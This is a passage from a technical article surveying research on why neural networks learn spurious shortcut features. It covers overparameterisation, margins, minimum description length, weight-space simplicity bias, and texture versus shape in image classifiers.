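| Reweighted | Large, with zero training error | Over 60% | 42.4% or more |

Average error, by contrast, was lowest in large models. The groups with the highest error were the smallest ones, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though the large models classified every training example in these groups correctly. Ordinary training left the worst group with high error at every model size, so size did not create the problem in these experiments, but large models lost the benefit of reweighting.

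Sagawa and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data in which the core features were much noisier than the spurious ones. When they made the spurious features uninformative, or made the groups equally large, increasing the model's size no longer reduced its accuracy on the worst group.

A linear theory explains the results by the number of examples a model has to memorise. In this theory, the core feature is centred on the label, which is +1 or −1, but has a standard deviation of at least 1. Its sign is therefore wrong in at least 16 per cent of examples, and a model that relies on it would have to memorise at least 160 examples in every 1,000. A model that relies on a nearly noiseless spurious feature has to memorise only the minority of examples in which that feature disagrees with the label. Each memorised example adds to the squared norm of the weights, so the maximum-margin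 classifier, which has the smallest norm, relies on the feature with fewer exceptions.

The theorem applies when the minority share is at most 1 in 2,001 and there are at least 100 minority examples. With enough noise inputs, the worst-group error is then at least two thirds. Without noise inputs, a reweighted model can have a worst-group error below one quarter on such data. The 1 in 2,001 limit comes from the proof, and the same effect appeared in experiments with far larger minority shares.

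### Why discarding data can work better than reweighting

Reweighting the examples does not change the maximum-margin classifier. In the thousand-example case, counting each exception 19 times would balance the two groups, but the classifier would still have to satisfy the same 1,000 margin constraints with the smallest possible parameters. Reweighting does matter in a model too small to fit every example, because it determines which errors the model makes.

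Discarding majority examples does change the requirements. If only 50 of the 950 remain, any weight on the spurious feature lowers the margins in one group as much as it raises them in the other, so the best weight is zero. The core part contributes 0.2 to every margin and the noise inputs supply the other 0.8, so the model still memorises, but equally in both groups. It classifies all new examples correctly.

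Sagawa and colleagues tried this on real images by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 per cent of the CelebA training data and 4.6 per cent of Waterbirds. Larger models now had lower error on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large model trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 and 11.3 per cent for the best small reweighted model.

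A strong penalty on large weights also helped large reweighted models by keeping them from reaching zero training error, but it raised their average error.

### Geometric skew

Sagawa and colleagues' theory assumes that the core feature is noisy, but networks use the background even though a bird's shape completely determines the label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from the simplest such case, where the core feature and the spurious feature are each +1 or −1 and the core feature always equals the label. The maximum-margin classifier then ignores the spurious feature, whatever the minority share, so something else must explain why it uses that feature on real data.

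Their explanation is that real examples of a class differ from one another, so fitting more of them takes larger weights. They observed this for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs, and suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples.

Let A be the norm of the smallest core weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let m be the norm of the smallest core weights that do so for the minority examples alone. Because there are few minority examples, m can be much smaller than A. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. Suppose the model also puts a weight s on a spurious feature with the values +1 and −1.

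The spurious feature subtracts s from every minority margin, so the core weights have to provide 1 + s there, which takes a norm of at least (1 + s)m. Fitting the data with the core feature alone takes a norm of A, so the minimum-norm solution has a norm of at most A. Hence (1 + s)m ≤ A, or s ≤ A/m − 1. If the minority takes as large a norm to fit as the whole dataset, s cannot be above zero, as happens in the simplest case.

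For majority examples, the core weights have to provide only 1 − s. If s is below 1, dividing the core weights by 1 − s produces a classifier that fits everything without the spurious feature, so the core weights must have norm at least (1 − s)A. A solution can therefore have norm much smaller than A only if s is close to 1. When m is small, such a solution exists, in which the spurious feature fits the majority and the core weights need to fit only the exceptions. The theorem gives the bound s ≥ 1 − 2√(m/A).

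If m/A is 0.01, for example, s is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a majority example's margin by 2s, or at least 1.6, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. Because m/A falls with the minority share, this result connects the strength of the correlation with the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

### Statistical skew

Training approaches the maximum-margin classifier only if it continues indefinitely. Nagarajan and colleagues found a second problem, which they call statistical skew, when training stops after a finite time. It occurs even in the simplest case, where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature.

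With the exponential loss, e^(−margin), the spurious part of the output levels off at ½ ln((1 − λ)/λ), the same limit as in the logistic calculation for separate subnetworks. This limit is 1.1 when the minority share λ is 0.1. The core part keeps growing, but only roughly as the logarithm of the training time. It therefore takes a training time of roughly e¹¹, or 60,000, for the core part to reach ten times the spurious part, and e²², or 3.6 billion, to reach twenty times.

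If a spurious feature contributes a tenth as much as the core feature to a model's output, it leads to errors only if it becomes more than ten times as strong in deployment.

To separate this effect from geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Repeating an example does not change the maximum-margin classifier, so any difference must come from the course of training. Networks trained on the repeated data depended more on the spurious feature, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study the same kind of delay and derive a lower bound on the additional training needed to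 learn more than the majority's traits.

### A perfect core feature and room for only the exceptions

The solution with 51 units of squared weight used 50 of the 1,000 noise inputs. A model may therefore need only enough capacity to memorise the exceptions, not the whole dataset. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a linear model with fewer weights than training examples can still rely more on the spurious feature than on a core feature that always predicts the label correctly.

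In the experiment, the core feature equals the label, the spurious feature is ten times as large, and the other 298 inputs are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples, 10 per cent of them from the minority, fitted them all with a loss of about one billionth. On new examples, it was right about 90 per cent of the time for the majority and 30 per cent for the minority.

The model memorises the minority examples by adding their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, to its weights. With d noise inputs and k minority examples, this raises each minority example's margin by about d. Any other example's noise is unrelated to the sum, so that example's margin changes by a random amount of about √(kd). If d is much larger than k, this change is much smaller than d, so the model can correct the exceptions with little effect on the majority.

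The theorem requires that fewer than a tenth of the training examples are exceptions, that d exceeds k by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size, and that the spurious feature is large enough. Under these conditions, the spurious part of the output is larger than the core part, and accuracy on new minority examples is no better than chance. This is a stronger result than showing that the spurious weight is non-zero, since a non-zero weight can be harmless.

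Puli and colleagues trace the problem to the preference for large margins. The maximum-margin classifier must give every example a margin of at least 1, but some margins can be much larger. A model that uses only the core feature would give all examples the same margin. They prove that, in this setting, a linear model with fewer weights than examples must use only the core feature if its margins on the training data are all equal.

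They therefore designed loss functions, called margin control, that penalise margins beyond a certain point. One adds a penalty on the squared output, as Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed for gradient starvation. Another shrinks confident outputs before calculating the loss, so the loss is lowest when all margins have the same moderate value.

They tested four such losses on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are associated with the label "toxic". These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over two runs.

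| Loss, and how the researchers chose training settings | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, using group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Margin control, using group labels | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Ordinary, without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Margin control, without group labels | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The theorem does not fully explain these gains, because the networks had more weights than training examples, and in that case equal margins do not rule out a shortcut. In the thousand-example case, the solution with the smallest weights has all 1,000 margins exactly equal to 1, yet the model still gets every new minority example wrong. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that large models have many solutions with equal margins, and they also penalised large weights in the experiments.

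Margins may also explain why ordinary training is sensitive to its settings. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. In the best run, which used a high learning rate and a strong penalty, the two groups had similar losses. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings kept the margins from growing.

### When no interpolating learner succeeds

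Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that, in some settings, no interpolating learner (one that fits all the training data) can avoid relying on the spurious feature, even though a non-interpolating learner can. In those settings, replacing the maximum-margin classifier with another that fits all the data would not solve the problem, though it might in others.

The training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, and the learner knows which environment each example came from. Each input is the sum of the label times a core direction, the label times θ times a spurious direction, and random Gaussian noise. The number θ sets the strength and sign of the spurious correlation. It is 1 in the first environment and has another fixed value in the second. The aim is an invariant classifier, one that does not depend on the spurious direction. The measure of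 success is the robust error, which is the error for the worst θ between −1 and 1.

The theorem shows that, for suitable signal strengths, noise and number of inputs, a learner that doesn't have to fit every example can, with at least 99 per cent probability, make the robust error as small as desired. Under the same conditions, and again with at least 99 per cent probability, any learner whose linear classifier has at least a fixed positive margin on every training example has a robust error of at least one half. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller one requires a stronger spurious signal relative to the core signal. An invariant interpolator exists, because the core direction separates the data, but no learner can reliably identify it from the training examples.

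This happens because the inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples. The examples are the learner's only source of information about the core direction, so only the part of its weights that is a weighted sum of those examples is useful. To give every example a positive margin, the sum has to include enough of each example's own noise. It therefore includes a certain amount of every example from the first environment, which also brings in the spurious direction. Examples from the second environment could cancel this if their spurious correlation were reversed strongly enough, but the theorem excludes that case.

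The successful learner first trains a separate classifier for each environment on half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose a weight for each classifier, so that the average combined output for positive examples is the same in both environments. If θ is 1 in one environment and −½ in the other, giving the second classifier twice the weight of the first cancels the spurious part. The second stage sets only two weights, so it cannot memorise its half of the data.

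Wald and colleagues tested several existing methods for learning invariant classifiers on simulated data. The methods helped when there were few inputs, but once the classifiers fitted every training example (interpolated), their robust accuracy approached that of ordinary training. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise the rate of missed positives across backgrounds stopped working at around 1,000 random features, where the model began to interpolate. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the gap in this rate between backgrounds by an average of 20 per cent at all sizes. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but it rules out a general guarantee of invariance for all interpolating learners.

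### Fitting wrong labels

A wrong label is also an exception to the intended rule. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a model that uses the core feature must memorise those 200 examples to reach zero training error. Models with higher accuracy on the training distribution usually also do better on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this pattern can reverse: among models that had fitted many wrong labels, the more accurate ones did worse on shifted data.

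To memorise wrong labels, a model has to put weight on irrelevant inputs. Suppose it gives 100 of them a weight of 0.1 each. If these inputs vary independently between +1 and −1, their contributions mostly cancel and typically change the output by about 1. If a shift moves every one of them by 1 in the direction that lowers the output, the output falls by 10. More training data can make this worse, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset. In a simulation with 300 inputs, only one of them relevant, and 20 per cent wrong labels, more data raised accuracy on unshifted data but lowered it on shifted data. When the labels were correct, more data raised both.

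The researchers also trained networks on coloured handwritten digits. Ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together when none or 15 per cent of the labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions at 20 and 25 per cent. They then trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a spurious feature, with a label noise rate of 50 per cent. The relation between the two accuracies was negative for models that had fitted every label. It was positive for models that had not done so because of early stopping, stronger penalties or smaller size, and for models trained on clean labels. Spurious correlations without label noise did not reverse the relation.

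The theorem assumes that the shift works against the model's learned weights. In the simulation, the reversal faded as the shift became unrelated to those weights, so wrong labels do not make a model vulnerable to every kind of shift.

### When memorising is harmless and larger models do better

When the data distribution doesn't shift between training and testing, a model can often memorise noise and still do well on new examples, which researchers call benign overfitting. Bayat and colleagues illustrate this with a regression task in which the target values contain random errors. When the inputs had no noise, the model had to distort the function it learned to fit the errors, and did badly on new inputs. When the inputs had a little noise specific to each example, the model learned the true function and used that noise only to fit the errors, which shows that the capacity to memorise can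 also protect what a model has learned. With ten times as much noise, it learned the function only partly and memorised much of the rest.

Larger models do not always do worse on minority groups either. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image and language architectures under ordinary training, without reweighting. Increasing model size never clearly reduced worst-group accuracy. It made little difference in networks trained from random weights, but it improved worst-group accuracy in pretrained networks on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a pretrained ResNet-152 was about 18 per cent lower than that of a pretrained ResNet-18.

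These results are compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that ordinary training did badly at every model size and that larger models did worse under reweighting. Pretraining may make the core feature easier to use, much like strengthening it in the thousand-example case. If its strength there were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the core rule would need only 25 units of squared weight, compared with 51 for the spurious rule and its exceptions. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation, and larger pretrained models did not clearly do better on CelebA.

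Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, prove that overparameterisation always improves minority performance in a random features model when the majority and minority groups follow different linear rules. In a plain linear model, it can worsen it. But both groups have the same distribution of inputs, so no spurious feature matches the label in one group and contradicts it in the other. The theorem therefore does not cover shortcuts like the background in Waterbirds.

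Recent work has not produced a general rule for when increasing model size hurts. For ordinary training, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss on the training distribution. Some reliance can lower that loss, so choosing a model size by ordinary test performance may favour a model that uses the shortcut.

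*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) even reports a case where a smaller minority share helped. The task was to tell whether the sum of a list of integers is odd or even, and the shortcut was to check only the largest number. Lowering the minority share from 0.5 to 0.1 made models substantially more likely to learn the intended rule, but only if they had enough capacity. The proposed explanation is that large models fit the majority examples so quickly that these soon produce almost no gradient, so further learning comes mostly from the exceptions. In the XOR model, the same loss of gradient instead delayed learning of the core feature.

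## How the amount of data and the length of a rule change what is learned

A description of the data that relies on a spurious rule must also record each exception to that rule, and the number of exceptions grows with the dataset. A more complicated rule with fewer exceptions takes longer to state but adds less per example, so a model should learn it instead once there is enough data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, estimate how much data is needed by measuring the length of the rule and of its exceptions in bits.

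### The bits in a rule and the bits in its errors

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a rule that gives each possible label a probability, and then the extra information the receiver needs to recover the actual labels. With an ideal code, a label that has probability q under the rule takes −log₂ q bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore add the most bits to the message.

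The minimum description length principle is to choose the rule that makes the whole message shortest. If the labels contain noise, part of the message is unavoidable under any rule. Leaving out that constant part, the best rule p is the one that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p).

Here L(p) is the length of the rule in bits and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the receiver needs because the rule's probabilities differ from the true ones.

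For the shortcut of copying x₃, D depends only on the minority share λ. If the core feature determines the label, and the rule gives probability 1 − λ to the label that x₃ indicates, then D is −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂(1 − λ). D is 0.81 bits per label when λ is 0.25, 0.47 when it is 0.1 and 0.08 when it is 0.01. With no exceptions, D is zero, and no amount of data offsets the extra length of the intended rule.

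Memorising the exceptions does not change the comparison. Listing which λN of the N examples are exceptions takes about N × D bits, so the list adds as many bits to the rule as it removes from the encoding of the errors.

### Two thresholds

The numbers in this example are invented. A spurious rule is 200 bits long and needs 0.30 extra bits per label. The intended rule is 1,000 bits long and needs 0.05 extra bits per label, because the core feature leaves a little of the label unexplained. An environment-specific rule identifies which camera took each picture, then uses whatever correlated with the label in that camera's pictures. It is 9,000 bits long and needs no extra bits per label.

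| Training examples | Spurious rule | Intended rule | Environment-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **500** | 1,050 | 9,000 |
| 3,200 | **1,160** | **1,160** | 9,000 |
| 20,000 | 6,200 | **2,000** | 9,000 |
| 160,000 | 48,200 | **9,000** | **9,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 300,200 | 51,000 | **9,000** |

Each entry is the total number of bits, with the lowest in bold. Two rules tie when the number of examples, N, equals the difference in their lengths divided by the difference in the bits they need per label. The learner therefore switches from the simple shortcut to the intended rule at 800/0.25 = 3,200 examples, and from the intended rule to the complex shortcut at 8,000/0.05 = 160,000.

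The upper threshold exists only because the intended rule is not the most accurate one on the training distribution, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. If the core feature fully determined the label, no other rule could be more accurate, and more data would never make the learner switch away from the intended rule.

A stronger spurious correlation raises the lower threshold. If the spurious rule needed only 0.10 extra bits per label, the learner would need 16,000 examples to abandon it. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lowers this threshold, because a pretrained network already contains some of the structure the intended rule needs. Cutting that rule's length from 1,000 to 400 bits would reduce the threshold from 3,200 examples to 800.

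They also point out that limiting the training data could keep a learner below the upper threshold. To do this, the designers would have to estimate the threshold, which depends on the length and accuracy of a rule they may not have thought of.

### Measuring the length of a rule by how fast a network learns it

The ideal value for L(p) would be the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate in general. Marty and colleagues instead use prequential coding, which transmits labels without transmitting the rule itself. The sender transmits a few labels, and both sides train identical networks on them. The sender then uses the network's predictions to encode the next labels, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. Early labels take extra bits because the network predicts them badly. The estimate of L(p) is the total number of these extra bits sent before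 the network reaches its final performance.

Suppose each label takes 1 bit to encode for the first 100 examples, 0.4 bits for the next 400 and 0.2 bits after that. The rule's length is the total excess over 0.2 bits per label, which is 80 bits for the first 100 examples plus 80 bits for the next 400, or 160 bits. A rule is short in this sense if a network learns it from few examples.

The researchers estimated the length of a rule that uses one feature, such as colour, by shuffling all the other features in the training data and training networks on samples of increasing size. They then measured the rule's errors on ordinary data. They also counted partly learned versions of each rule as candidates, since a network may learn the rough shape of a digit long before the finer details of handwriting.

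### Coloured digits and watermarks

To test these predictions, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The images came from two environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the colour experiment, a quarter of the images came from the second environment, so copying the colour gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time, while using the digit's shape always did. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on many, with the change at about the predicted dataset size.

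In the watermark experiment, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. Environment alone was useless too, but colour and environment together determined the label, like x₁ and x₂ in the three-bit table. The researchers flipped 15 per cent of the labels before colouring the digits, which limited a shape-based rule to 85 per cent accuracy. The last column of pixels in each image held a watermark, one of 50 random patterns for each environment. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment, decode the colour and get even the flipped labels right. As predicted, networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark when they had more data.

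The researchers then varied the strength of the features and the number of watermarks. Networks abandoned colour earlier when its link to the label was noisier, and they switched away from shape later when there were more watermarks. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The points also lay close to the line on which the two are equal, which rules out a large constant error.

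However, the trained networks shifted gradually from one feature to the next, while the theory predicts an abrupt, complete switch. The candidate rules each used a separate set of features, so the calculation left out mixtures of rules. The networks had only two hidden layers, because estimating a rule's length requires training many networks from scratch.

The estimate of L(p) also comes from the same architecture and optimiser whose behaviour it predicts. The experiments therefore show that the speed at which a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it uses when both are present. They do not explain why networks learn some rules from so few examples.

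### Simple functions fill more of the weight space

One explanation is that most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions, so a network tends to learn a simple function however it is trained. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) gave random weights to networks with seven input bits and recorded which function each one computed. Mingard and colleagues report that the probability of a function was at most about 2^(−aK + b), where K is the compressed length of its list of outputs and a and b are constants. If a is 1, increasing K by 10 bits makes this upper limit about 1,000 times lower.

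The preference for simple functions has to be this strong because there are so many more complex ones. The number of functions with compressed length K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a network with random weights is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. Mingard and colleagues found this nearly flat distribution in networks with tanh activations and a narrow spread of random weights. With a wide spread, each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that random weights usually produced one of those.

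Training data rule out the functions that do not fit them, but do not change the relative shares of weight space that the remaining functions occupy. A learner for the three-bit table might draw random weights until it got all four training rows right. It would then choose each of the 16 functions that fit those rows in proportion to that function's share of the weight space. If "copy x₃" had eight times the share of x₁x₂, the learner would choose it eight times as often.

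For both spreads of random weights, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the share of each level of complexity by the chance that functions at that level would fit the training data. SGD does not draw weights at random, but this calculation matched the main features of what it learned. With the wide spread, SGD typically found functions more complex than the target, so it did not make up for the weaker initial preference for simple functions.

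### Guessing the weights

A more direct test is to do without gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. The networks had more than 10,000 weights and were trained on 2 to 32 examples to tell two classes of images apart. Their accuracy on new images was comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that generalise badly.

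Chiang and colleagues explain in their slides that they compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights, and that SGD would have done much better without this restriction.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the work of Chiang and colleagues, who had started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. A network with weights this large is very confident as soon as it classifies the training set correctly, so SGD in effect stops early. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the large weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and Guess and Check 82.8 per cent. From standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guess and Check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change their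 classifications.

Guessing labels at random would give about 50 per cent accuracy, so most of the gain over chance did not need gradient descent. However, SGD removed more than three quarters of the remaining errors. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, accuracy rose in almost all cases, even though those networks already made no training errors.

Wider networks did better with SGD but about the same with Guess and Check, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse with Guess and Check and did not improve with SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture. The experiments could use only tiny datasets because Guess and Check relies on chance, and a random function fits 16 binary labels on average once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels about once in four billion.

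Theoretical results are also mixed. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study matrix factorisation, where a network multiplies several weight matrices to reconstruct a large matrix from a few measurements. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that its rows are all combinations of a few patterns. They prove that as the network gets wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one set of random weights and ignoring the data. They also prove that Guess and Check becomes perfect as a linear network with suitably scaled weights gets deeper. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

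Width hurts because the product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix of independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements doesn't help predict the rest of the matrix. Depth helps, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found for images. They speculate that deeper networks would also do well under Guess and Check with enough data, but guessing takes too much computation to test this.

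Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove an upper bound on the error of ReLU networks of width W and depth D. Suppose a smaller network, of width w and depth d, explains the data. If a learner picks at random from all the weight settings within a fixed range that fit n training examples, its error on new inputs is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The large network can contain the small one in very many ways, so the learner is more likely to pick one of these settings than one that generalises badly. The bound grows with W, so it guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough for a fixed n. It is therefore compatible with the result on wide matrix factorisation.

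This theorem covers only new inputs drawn from the training distribution, so the small network that fits the data may compute a shortcut. In the three-bit table, two ReLU units can copy x₃, while the standard way to compute x₁x₂ takes four. The theorem holds for either network but implies nothing about the four unseen rows.

### Activation functions can reverse the preference

If the preference comes from the weight space, changing the architecture should change it, even before training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to many kinds of network and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways: how quickly the output oscillates, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how much a compression program can shorten it.

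Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as depth and weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, raised complexity, while changing the network's width had no effect on it.

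Teney and colleagues also built a network that gives slow and fast oscillations equal weight, so by that measure it does not prefer simple functions. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network was practically useless. Guess and Check did not find good solutions in it either, although the method still worked in an ordinary network with a different loss function. The success of Guess and Check therefore depends on an architecture that already favours suitable functions.

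The researchers also ran an experiment with a spurious feature. Each input showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and the network had to output a number that increased with both the digit and the intensity of the colour. They multiplied the input of every activation function by a constant. In tanh, Gaussian and sine networks, a small constant made the network rely on colour, an intermediate one improved its recognition of the digit, and larger ones reduced its accuracy on the digit again. The network therefore did best when the complexity it was biased towards matched that of the intended function, and simply biasing it towards more complex functions would not have solved the problem. However, the constant also multiplies the gradients of the weights, so this experiment doesn't completely separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

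In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an inner loop to train a network with a fixed activation function and an outer loop to adjust that function to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended at a smooth variant already in common use, with little gain in accuracy. When the task was instead to output the class of the same images as a number, new and irregular activation functions did clearly better, and the networks computed more complex functions. In tests of shortcut learning, different learned activation functions steered networks towards different image features.

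Experiments also support accounts based on gradient descent. *The Rich and the Simple* found that replacing SGD with Adam made the same network rely more on the core feature. Architecture and optimiser can each change which feature a network uses, so neither fully explains shortcuts. The Guess and Check experiments do not show which matters more for shortcuts, because they did not make a spurious feature compete with a core one. SGD's advantage in Peleg and Hein's experiments was accompanied by larger margins, and in the linear models with memorised exceptions, a preference for large margins led to the shortcut.

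### Three measures of simplicity, three different winners

"Simplicity" has meant several things in these accounts, and the measures can disagree. Suppose each input has 1,000 bits, and let x₁ to x₇ stand for seven bits scattered through it. One possible rule is to output x₁x₃ if x₁ and x₂ agree and x₁x₄ if they differ. As a polynomial, this is

½x₁x₃ + ½x₂x₃ + ½x₁x₄ − ½x₂x₄,

which has degree 2. Another rule is the product x₅x₆x₇, and a third is the product of all 1,000 bits. All three give the same answer on exactly a quarter of the possible inputs. If the training data come only from that quarter, every one of these rules fits perfectly.

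A rule that uses only some of 1,000 input bits has to specify which ones, and this takes about 10 bits of description per position. The rule "multiply all the input bits" doesn't need this description because it uses every position.

| Rule | Degree | Inputs used | Description needed to name the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₃ or x₁x₄, depending on x₂ | **2** | 4 | About 40 bits |
| x₅x₆x₇ | 3 | **3** | About 30 bits |
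| Product of all the bits | 1,000 | 1,000 | **None** |

The rule with the lowest degree, the rule with the fewest inputs and the rule with the shortest description are all different here. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore can't predict which of the three a network will learn unless it specifies a measure of simplicity. These measures also disagreed in a real case, the Transformer that learned to take the smaller of two numbers, which is a short rule but has degree 4.

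In experiments by Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, the three complexity measures were correlated across random networks, but the competing rules in a dataset are not drawn at random. Even a good match in complexity was not always enough, as some activation functions failed on a modular arithmetic task however the researchers tuned them. A short description also does not guarantee a function a large share of the weight space, because 2^(−aK + b) is only an upper limit on the function's probability.

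Prequential length, which Marty and colleagues measure, can even reverse the ranking of rules by description length. Each label adds one bit to it while the network is still guessing. Abbe and colleagues' network failed to learn a product of 30 bits from 100,000 examples in random order of difficulty, so if it was still guessing at the end, its prequential length for that rule was already about 100,000 bits.

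## Spurious features found in image, medical and language models

Researchers studying a network trained on real photographs or text, rather than artificial data, first have to find out which features it uses, and the answer can depend on the test they choose. A network that relies on a spurious feature may not have learned the core feature, or it may have learned it but not use it.

### A cat with elephant skin

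A well-known claim about image networks is that they recognise objects by texture, while people go by shape. Texture is a good guide in ordinary photographs, where nearly everything with elephant skin is an elephant. Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and others separated texture from shape using cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a cat filled in with elephant skin, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane made of clock faces. People named the shape almost every time, but four image classifiers tended to name the texture.

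Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, got similar results with VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the surface of a different object. The network's first choice matched the shape for only five of them, and the correct shape ranked 209th on average among its outputs. The network seemed to depend more on shape than on texture for artefacts and other rigid objects, but more on texture for animals.

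In a further experiment, the researchers separated global shape (an object's overall form) from local shape (its outline over short stretches). Disrupting the global shape while keeping the local features reduced human accuracy to 28 per cent, but networks gave the same labels as before. Changing the local contours instead made the networks fail but gave people no difficulty. The networks did have some information about shape, but only over short stretches of outline.

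### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion Geirhos and others drew from the cue-conflict images. The texture in those images also carried colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer could come from any of the three. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which made it more available than the shape. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

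Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. To suppress texture, they smoothed the image with a filter that mostly preserves edges. To suppress colour, they turned the image grey, and to suppress shape, they cut it into squares and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the global shape, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up much of the local shape. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. The people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a list.

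This table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
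| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed from the images and nearly three quarters when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. Without local shape, the ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 28 per cent for the basic version. The two have the same architecture, so the improvement must come from training. The modern recipe varies the training images more, regularises more strongly and trains for longer. However, EfficientNet and some other networks with up-to-date training still depended heavily on local shape.

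The comparison between texture and shape is less even than the table suggests. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of an image's texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only 18 per cent of its shape. Networks may have done better on the smoothed images partly because half the texture was still there. Shuffling also adds straight edges that were not in the photograph. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them and can introduce such artefacts. They also picked most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with great confidence, so the results may not hold for harder pictures.

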